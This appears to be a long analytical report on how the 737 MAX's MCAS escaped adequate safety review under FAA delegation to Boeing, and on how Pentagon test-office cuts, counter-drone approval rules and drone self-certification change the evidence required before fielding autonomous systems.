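Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended the function to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. The force of the air on the tail falls with the square of speed, so at half the speed the stabiliser has to tilt about four times as far for the same effect. Christopher Hart, who chaired an international review for the FAA, wrote that MCAS had grown from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". On the accident flights, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second for nine or ten seconds at a time, a total of about two and a half degrees each time.

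### Three flights with a faulty reading

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

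Accounts differ on how the crew worked this out. The NTSB, which used the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report, says the crew noticed the automatic movements. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) credits a third pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat. If the committee is right, the flight is weak evidence that an ordinary crew of two could have coped.

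The same aircraft crashed the next day with different pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement with their switches, but the last few only partly.

On 7 November the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently set them the following March, but the stabiliser was still tilted and they had to keep pulling on the control column. Flight data suggest that the electric motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and the aircraft dived.

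### Four seconds to respond

Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard in normal flight, two classes below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly.

Under FAA guidance, test pilots allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would also respond within four seconds, during which MCAS would move the stabiliser by just over one degree. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of Hart's review, questions this assumption. The review team, drawn from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is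 coming. In a NASA study, qualified airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator. The NTSB found that the testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate a sensor fault that might make MCAS do so. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews therefore had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first, instead of identifying a single problem as the pilots in the simulator did.

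Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would completely undo each movement before the next. But if they undo only four-fifths of each 2.5-degree movement, half a degree remains each time, and after six activations the stabiliser is three degrees out of position.

### How the low-speed version escaped a new analysis

Boeing's last documented safety analysis of MCAS covered revision C of the software's requirements, which applied only to high speeds. Engineers added low-speed values to a table in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of revision D or E.

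The NTSB says that Boeing did reassess the hazard after the 2016 change, by having pilots try it in a simulator, and decided that the rating still applied. Both accounts can be true, because Boeing repeated a kind of test that left out the faulty sensor but didn't update the written analysis, where someone might have noticed the omission.

The engineers didn't look again because they thought high speed was the critical case. They also didn't regard MCAS as new, because a version of it already flew on a military tanker. They had already analysed what they considered the worst sensor failure, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a wrong reading, and rated it catastrophic, so they saw no need to update that analysis when they added MCAS. But a single wrong reading is much more likely than that combination, and on the MAX it was enough to start MCAS.

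Certification rules also encouraged a narrow assessment. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. For a derivative, the FAA requires the manufacturer to assess the parts it has changed and any parts those changes affect, but not every interaction across the whole aircraft. The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that it didn't adequately address the combined effect of many changes.

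### What did the FAA and the pilots know?

Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, and Boeing may have briefed them on it. But the certification documents described it across several revised 737 reports and never clearly explained its sensor inputs or the limits of its authority. Boeing didn't update its certification plans to describe the low-speed version. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions about pilots appeared only in Boeing's internal papers.

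The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, because the system used the stabiliser in a new way. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

Airline pilots knew even less, because the published version of their operating manual left out the description of MCAS that had appeared in a draft. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need was therefore not fully aware of the function either. Boeing had also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, had bought the MAX as their first 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had moved to the MAX without flying the earlier model.

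The review team doesn't say who removed the description or why. House investigators accused Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots and withholding crucial information from the FAA and customers, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

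US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the government. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a company can set up a unit whose members check the company's designs and make findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and supervises the rest.

For the 737 MAX, the FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans, and later delegated more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, but then delegated those too. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and they had to cover every Boeing airliner programme as well as make their own findings.

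Unit members have a conflict of interest, because finding a problem may delay an aircraft that their employer needs to sell. FAA interviews with members of Boeing's unit had already led to a finding of undue pressure. Members also had to try to settle difficult questions within the unit before taking them to FAA specialists, and they had to give the unit a summary of any conversation with the FAA.

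Most aviation authorities delegate for a good reason, though. Manufacturers employ more specialists than any agency could, and the best expert on a new flight control system is often one of the people who designed it. An agency that refused to delegate would have to hire hundreds of these specialists away from industry, and their knowledge would gradually go out of date. The review team concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the authority stays involved.

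The safety record also gives some support to delegation. When the team reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and one passenger had been killed on a US airline in more than a decade. But better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed to that record. The US figure excludes both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

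### Was the FAA captured or just uninformed?

Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "regulatory capture", in which an agency serves the industry it regulates. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, gave a milder explanation in 2021. The audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weak guidance and poor communication led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

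More staff and clearer documents would help an uninformed regulator but might not help a captured one. The international review supports parts of both explanations, since it found too few specialists and signs of pressure on Boeing's unit. A later Senate Commerce Committee investigation, which began with whistleblowers, gave some support to the House view. Committee staff concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. By then the FAA knew what was wrong with MCAS, so ignorance can't explain that episode.

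The investigators also disagreed about whether the MAX had met the rules. Boeing and the FAA suggested that it had, and the House staff replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the rules were flawed. The review team was less sure that the aircraft complied, and asked the FAA to re-examine several findings, including those on how Boeing had tested its behaviour near a stall.

### The 2020 law and what Boeing may approve now

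Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how crews use an aircraft. The FAA now also approves each member of the manufacturer's unit that does delegated work. Before it delegates findings on a critical new feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about pilots behind that feature.

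The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 further recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. But in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, the inspector general doubted that the FAA's supervision could identify the next serious problem in Boeing's unit.

The MAX 10, the largest MAX, is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the Act. The FAA approved it on 20 October 2026. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that the aircraft has an improved angle-of-attack system and that pilots can silence false stall and speed warnings. Airlines have until October 2029 to make these changes to existing MAX aircraft.

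Boeing flew the MAX 10 for more than 2,000 hours in tests. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, the 3/r rule would support only the claim that such failures happen less than about once every 670 hours, so confidence in the aircraft still rests mainly on analysis of its design. Boeing had planned to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2020, and Airbus gained sales during the delay, according to Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026). The Act caused only part of the delay, since Boeing also had to deal with a fault in the engines' anti-ice system.

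The FAA has returned some of Boeing's authority. Before delivery, every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all of them again. Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* that the agency did so because inspections had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own.

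Alternating weeks was a sensible trial, because the aircraft came from the same factories and only the certifier changed. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and might have taken extra care. The trial also tested only how well Boeing checks finished aircraft. The fault in MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector could have passed every MAX on the production line without finding it. The July decision therefore doesn't show that Boeing's unit can safely approve the design of a new flight control function.

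### When the regulator can't read the system

The FAA could have understood MCAS, because the system's rules fit in a paragraph. An engineer who saw them together might well have asked what would happen if a sensor was faulty. A regulator could have every weight of a neural network and still not see an equivalent fault, so the regulator would depend even more on what the developer chose to test and report.

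A regulator that relies on the manufacturer's assessment shouldn't also let the manufacturer decide which changes need another review. Boeing's engineers sincerely thought the low-speed version of MCAS was a minor extension of a familiar system. A rule could instead require a new review whenever a system gets a new sensor or more authority, operates in new conditions, or is retrained.

Random checks would help less than they seem to. Suppose a developer's own staff make 400 findings, eight of them seriously wrong, and the regulator has time to redo 20. If it selects them at random, it has about a one in three chance of catching any of the eight. It would do better to choose the findings about new or critical functions, but to do that it would need a complete description of each function in one place.

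The regulator can also insist on limits it can verify. On the two accident flights, the left and right sensors disagreed by about 20 and 59 degrees. A separate monitor that switched MCAS off whenever the sensors differed by more than five degrees would have stopped it on both flights, and the same monitor would work if a neural network were moving the stabiliser. It wouldn't help if both sensors were wrong in the same way, or if the network misinterpreted correct readings, so the regulator would also need to limit how far the network could move the stabiliser.

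Where safety depends on people stepping in, the regulator can test whether they would do so quickly enough without understanding the network. It could put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, trigger the failure without warning and with every alarm it would cause, and time their responses. The Senate findings suggest that the manufacturer's staff shouldn't be in the room.

For the remaining questions, a regulator can borrow experts who don't work for the manufacturer. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how the agency did this for the redesigned MCAS, appointing an independent team of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing. That team knew where to look because two aircraft had crashed. A team examining a learned system before approval would have no crash to guide it, so it would need the developer's data, including the failed tests,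 and enough time to search for unreported faults.

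## What do growing markets and military urgency do to the evidence required?

Military urgency and growing markets pressure authorities to approve systems sooner, often with less evidence or with evidence from people who want the approval. In the United States, the Pentagon has cut the office that oversees operational testing, told officials to treat delay as a risk, and started setting up a command that might test its own drones. In civil aviation, the FAA has proposed letting drone makers declare that their own aircraft meet the standards.

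### The Pentagon cuts its test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The office must approve test plans for the most expensive programmes, and it reports the results to the defence secretary and to Congress.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He justified the cuts in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), citing an internal review that had found redundant functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He ended contractor support within seven days and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

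The office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to the totals in GAO's table. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cite a higher starting figure of 126 from GAO's slides (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The office has therefore lost roughly half to two-thirds of its civilian posts, depending on the starting figure. Posts in air warfare fell from 14 to six, while the cyber programme lost only one of its ten.

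The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of those removed had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, there were almost four programmes for each civilian post by January 2026, up from about three before the cut.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. They lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed it, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the office lacks expertise in electronic warfare. This is a serious gap for autonomous systems because jamming is one of the first things an enemy is likely to try against a drone.

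GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it didn't confirm a case in which this had happened. The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, because the staff cuts are recent and an office with fewer people is less likely to find such faults. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

Much of the new autonomous equipment may fall outside the office's oversight anyway. By law it must oversee programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. An order for 20,000 drones at $50,000 each would cost $1 billion, well below the purchase threshold. The office can choose to oversee smaller programmes, but in February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the faster "middle tier" route. Its staff worry that the services could use that route to avoid tests.

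### Who objected, and what the public can no longer read

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". Unnamed sources quoted in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) said one motive was the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. Officials had feared oversight would slow the project and raise its cost. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, but Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department still hadn't provided an analysis to justify the reorganisation.

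By 31 July 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports from its public website, including some that had been public for years. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is a real danger, because a list of unfixed faults would help an enemy. But it is a better argument for leaving certain details out of new reports than for withdrawing old ones, which any serious adversary will have copied.

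In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if the acquisition risk is that the Pentagon wastes money on a drone that turns out to be useless. But if nobody tests the drone properly before it goes to war, soldiers will find its faults in combat, which increases operational risk.

### A new standard of evidence for counter-drone weapons

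On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, which include radars, jammers and interceptors. More and more drones had been flying over American bases and other sensitive sites. He wrote that "the Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). ExecutiveGov gives the fullest account of the rules.

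| Rule | How it saves time | What evidence it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Officials weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and explain every refusal in writing | Nobody can refuse out of habit | Officials may approve weak cases because a refusal takes more work |
| Officials use test results and approvals from other services and agencies | Nobody repeats a sound test | One flawed test may support many approvals |
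| Officials give interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk | Bases have some protection while the paperwork continues | The remaining tests may never take place |
| Services don't repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk | Small updates don't restart the review | A change that looks small may be dangerous |
| A requester who gets no answer within 30 days tells the secretary's office | Requests can't lie on a desk for months | Officials may decide before the tests are finished |

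The memo doesn't change the rules for using counter-drone systems or allow anyone to compromise public safety, according to the department's release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. In November, federal agencies also signed an agreement on countering drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

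Delay should, in principle, count as a risk. Suppose a base has a 1 per cent chance of a drone attack each day, an attack that gets through kills two people on average, and a new interceptor would stop half of the attacks. A 60-day safety review would then lead to 0.6 more deaths on average. If the review has a one in 20 chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill ten people, it would prevent 0.5 deaths on average. The base should probably accept the interceptor without waiting. At a quieter base, where attacks are a tenth as frequent, the same delay would lead to only 0.06 more deaths, and the review is clearly worth having.

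An official therefore needs to estimate both risks, but the memo makes the risk of approving much easier to ignore than the risk of refusing. A refusal requires a signed explanation and goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's counter-drone work. None of the published accounts mentions a similar requirement for approvals. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in the corrected copy of 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Even a correct refusal will then be recorded as a risk. If officials also had to sign a short statement of the evidence for each approval, they would have less reason to favour either answer.

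The reported corrections hardly affect the standard of evidence. They mostly change which lawyer receives completed legal reviews, although Hegseth also removed a line about that lawyer's office helping to coordinate a fielding review.

### Which results can move to another base?

Reusing earlier tests can save months, but some results from a test may be more reusable than others. If an interceptor has hit 300 target drones in a row over a desert, the 3/r rule supports a claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 shots. A base next to a town can use that result if it expects similar drones in similar weather.

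The town can't rely on the desert test to show that falling debris is harmless. If debris can land anywhere within 200 metres, the danger area is about 0.126 square kilometres. That area may be empty in the desert, but would hold about 250 people in a suburb with 2,000 residents per square kilometre. Under the memo, officials must reuse existing documents for commanders who face the same threat, even though the number of people living nearby can be very different.

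The rule against repeating safety reviews is more carefully limited, at least in the department's summary, because it applies only when the configuration and use are also the same. Whether a review can be skipped then depends largely on what counts as a material change. A new battery could count if it can catch fire, and retraining the software that distinguishes drones from small aircraft should always count. If the department listed such cases in advance, a project team that wanted to avoid a review couldn't decide for itself whether a change was material.

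The task force is also to keep a shared record of hazard assessments and safety measures. That could make reuse much safer, provided the record includes failures and the conditions of each test. Without those details, officials may not notice that nine approvals all rest on the same trial.

Thirty days can be long enough for a good test. In that time, ten interceptors that each make ten simulated decisions a day would complete 3,000 trials. But the 30 days run from the request, so a contractor could send the data on day 29. The memo's deadline for legal reviews is better because it generally gives lawyers ten days from when they receive the information they need. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the secretary's office is notified, but the request isn't approved by default.

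### Project Agincourt and the people who would test

Hegseth wants to change how the military buys and tests all types of drones. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and a one-year effort called Project Agincourt to prepare for it. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the project will bring operators, engineers and companies together in rapid cycles. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead the project.

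The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command should have an initial capability by 1 October, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws in time, the defence secretary can delegate the authority he already has.

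The plans do not make clear who would test the drones independently. An analysis in the National Law Review expects the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems to handle technology development and developmental testing. The same office will also recommend investments and design a faster buying process. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget and operational test authority, but only in its version of the annual defence bill.

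Buyers normally do some of the developmental testing, since engineers need to know what to fix. Operational testing by a drone's future users also has advantages, because they know the job and will be in danger if the drone fails. But if their commander has promised to field thousands of drones by a certain date, they will find it hard to recommend a delay. Someone outside the command should choose at least some of the test conditions and report the results to someone other than the commander. The operational test office could do this for the largest programmes, if it had enough people.

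Hegseth also wants the department to use exercises and, when possible, combat to decide which systems to buy in larger numbers. Combat has a great advantage over any test range because the enemy is real and adapts, but the results can be hard to interpret. If 60 of 100 drones don't return, their operators may never learn how many the enemy shot down, how many it jammed, and how many crashed because of a software fault. Failures in combat can also kill friendly forces, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

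### Failures at sea and on the range

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a US Navy test off California in which one autonomous boat stalled and another, built by a rival company, hit its side and vaulted over its deck. In a test a few weeks earlier, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software, which was a failure by interaction.

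In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported several failures of equipment from Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A. More than a dozen boats running Anduril's software had stopped responding during a Navy exercise. One of the company's interceptors, drones that ram other drones, had started a 22-acre fire at a test range in Oregon. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly, and that its engineers learn from them.

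Anduril is right that a test programme without failures is probably too easy. The crash of the YFQ-42A in April 2026 exposed a fault that eight months of flying had not. But a failure is only useful if engineers trace its cause, correct it and test the correction, and outsiders usually have to take the company's word that this has happened. The fire also shows that a test result from one site may not hold at another. The same interceptor, facing the same threat, may be safe over wet ground but not over dry grass.

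### Drone makers that certify themselves

Most civil drone operators have needed special permission to fly beyond their line of sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, called Part 108, for drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) flying no higher than 400 feet. The manufacturer would test its drone against an FAA-accepted industry standard, then sign a declaration of compliance. The FAA would not certify each design in the usual way, but it could inspect the manufacturer's evidence.

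The FAA has used such declarations for light sport aircraft since 2004. They are reasonable for small drones, because nobody is on board and full certification could cost more than the drone is worth. But some drones are much more dangerous than others. A 25-kilogram delivery drone at 20 metres per second has 5,000 joules of kinetic energy. A 600-kilogram farm drone at 30 metres per second has 270,000, which is 54 times as much. A declaration may be enough evidence to fly the farm drone over an empty field, but not over a town.

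Boeing misjudged the design of the 737 MAX even though the FAA had to approve it. The maker's judgment matters even more with a declaration. The FAA would have to compensate by inspecting some makers' evidence without warning and collecting reports of problems in service.

Regulators should ask for better evidence as the number of drones increases, because a crash rate that is tolerable for a small fleet may not be for a large one. Suppose 1,000 delivery drones each fly 1,000 hours a year and crash once every 100,000 hours on average. The fleet will have about ten crashes a year. If it grows to 100,000 drones with the same flying hours and crash rate, it will have about 1,000.

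Growth also provides that evidence. The first 1,000 drones would fly 300,000 hours in less than four months, whereas the hypothetical fleet of 100 drones described earlier would take ten years. A regulator could cap the size of the fleet and raise the cap whenever the record supported a lower crash rate. Operators would have to report every crash and which software version the drones were running, because without that information the flight hours would be of very little use as evidence.

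### Air taxis and cargo aircraft

Air taxis are small electric aircraft, most of which take off and land vertically. In September 2025 the US Department of Transportation opened a pilot programme that lets companies and local governments try out air taxis and similar aircraft, in some cases before the FAA has certified them. The trials should help cities learn about noise, landing sites and air traffic control, which manufacturers can't learn much about on their own airfields.

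The pilot programme will provide little evidence about rare accidents. If ten air taxis each fly 500 hours a year for three years without a serious failure, those 15,000 hours support only the claim that serious failures occur less than once in 5,000 hours. A good safety record in the programme therefore shouldn't be a reason to relax certification.

Reliable Robotics is working on a different market, cargo aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground. The pilot can't look out of the window for other aircraft, so the company has been testing a system that detects them and suggests how to avoid them. AVweb reports that the company has completed test flights around an airport in Hollister, California, under an FAA contract. The system uses ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the FAA developed.

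Airports are a hard case for traffic alerts because aircraft fly close together there on purpose. An alarm that is useful at cruising height might go off on every landing. The company tested real hardware against simulated traffic and then flew scripted encounters with other aircraft. Scripted encounters can show whether the alerts and suggested manoeuvres suit the situations the testers thought of, but those may not include, for example, a student pilot turning the wrong way in the traffic pattern.

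This is Reliable Robotics' own account, and it includes no error rates. But the company has given its data to the committees that write the standards for such systems. If the data is good, other companies and the FAA can save time by basing requirements on real flights, without having to trust one company's summary.

### The case for speed

Delaying approval also leads to deaths, which are easy to overlook because nobody investigates whether the unapproved system might have prevented them. Every year that F-16s flew without automatic ground collision avoidance, a pilot who fainted could hit the ground. A base that waits a year for an interceptor goes without its protection for that year, however good the final safety report is.

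Some lessons also come only from use, because no test team can anticipate everything that an enemy or ordinary customers will do. Hegseth cites Ukraine as proof that drones have to change as quickly as battlefield conditions. If a test takes a year and the enemy changes its jammers every few months, the results will be out of date by the time the test ends. Withholding a system until the evidence is complete may mean never using it, because each new version starts with no record.

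The Pentagon's ordinary process is hard to defend, since GAO's 2026 assessment found that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Complaints about testers date back to at least 2011, when the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* reported that the Pentagon's head of acquisition had appointed an independent team to examine claims that testing led to excessive cost and added time. But it is easy to blame testers for a delay when the real cause is a fault they found, such as a missile that doesn't work.

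### The case for caution

The people who decide to field a system early are often not the people it endangers. The Tornado's crew had no say in how the US Army tested Patriot. A family living beside a base can't refuse to have an interceptor fired over their house, and people living under a delivery route gain nothing from parcels sent to others. Soldiers accept some danger when they enlist, but they can reasonably expect their own side to have checked its weapons. An official who wants to accept a risk on other people's behalf should have to show that they benefit too, or that the benefit is large enough to justify exposing them to the risk.

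An early accident can also delay the benefits for everyone. In 1977 the landing gear of a New York Airways helicopter collapsed on the roof of the Pan Am Building. The accident killed four people on the roof and a woman on the street below, and the rooftop service never resumed. The restrictions on Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns had a similar effect. Air taxi companies now want to fly over New York. If one of them takes a chance and has an accident, more cautious companies can lose their market too, so letting each company choose its own level of risk doesn't protect the others.

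Early fielding is also difficult to reverse. By the time a fault appears, crews have learned to depend on the system, factories are producing it, and officials have staked their reputations on it. Advocates of early fielding usually promise to correct problems as they arise, but that promise is credible only if someone is able and willing to withdraw the system.

The case for deploying a system quickly is strongest when an attack is likely, the system can be switched off, and it protects the same people it puts at risk. An interceptor at a frontline base may meet all three conditions. An air taxi over a city meets hardly any of them, since its passengers have other ways to travel and the people below haven't agreed to the risk.

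### How to save time without losing evidence

Much of the time an approval takes is spent waiting rather than testing. Officials can shorten the wait by running legal, radio spectrum and safety reviews at the same time, and by setting deadlines that start when the data arrives. The counter-drone memo includes some of these measures, which are its least controversial part.

*The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* suggests letting validated results from developmental tests count towards operational findings. If engineers have already measured how far away a drone's camera detects a truck, operational testers needn't measure it again for the same version of the software. They can instead test how the system performs with tired crews and jammed radios. For this to work, operational testers must see the developmental tests early enough to ask for changes, a practice GAO recommends.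 That requires more testers at the start of a programme, but the Pentagon now has fewer of them.

The Department of Defense's guidebook for testing autonomous systems promotes continuous testing, runtime assurance and certification by task. Certification by task could save a lot of time, because an uncrewed jet might get approval to carry fuel or relay radio messages long before anyone trusts it with a missile. Every flight would add to the evidence about its engine and navigation. But approval for one task must not be extended to another just because the jet is already in use.

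Interim approvals can work the same way if they come with conditions. An interceptor might be approved for 90 days at one base, with every activation recorded and a named official required to review the record before renewing the approval. If nobody has collected the data by day 90, the approval should lapse. Otherwise the interceptor could stay in use permanently without completing its final tests.

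Sharing test data would save more time than sharing conclusions. A tester who can see the raw results from another base can quickly work out which of them apply to her own. If she has only a signed approval, she must either repeat the test or accept the approval without checking the results. GAO raised the possibility of a Pentagon repository for test data, so that the test office would no longer depend on a contractor's.
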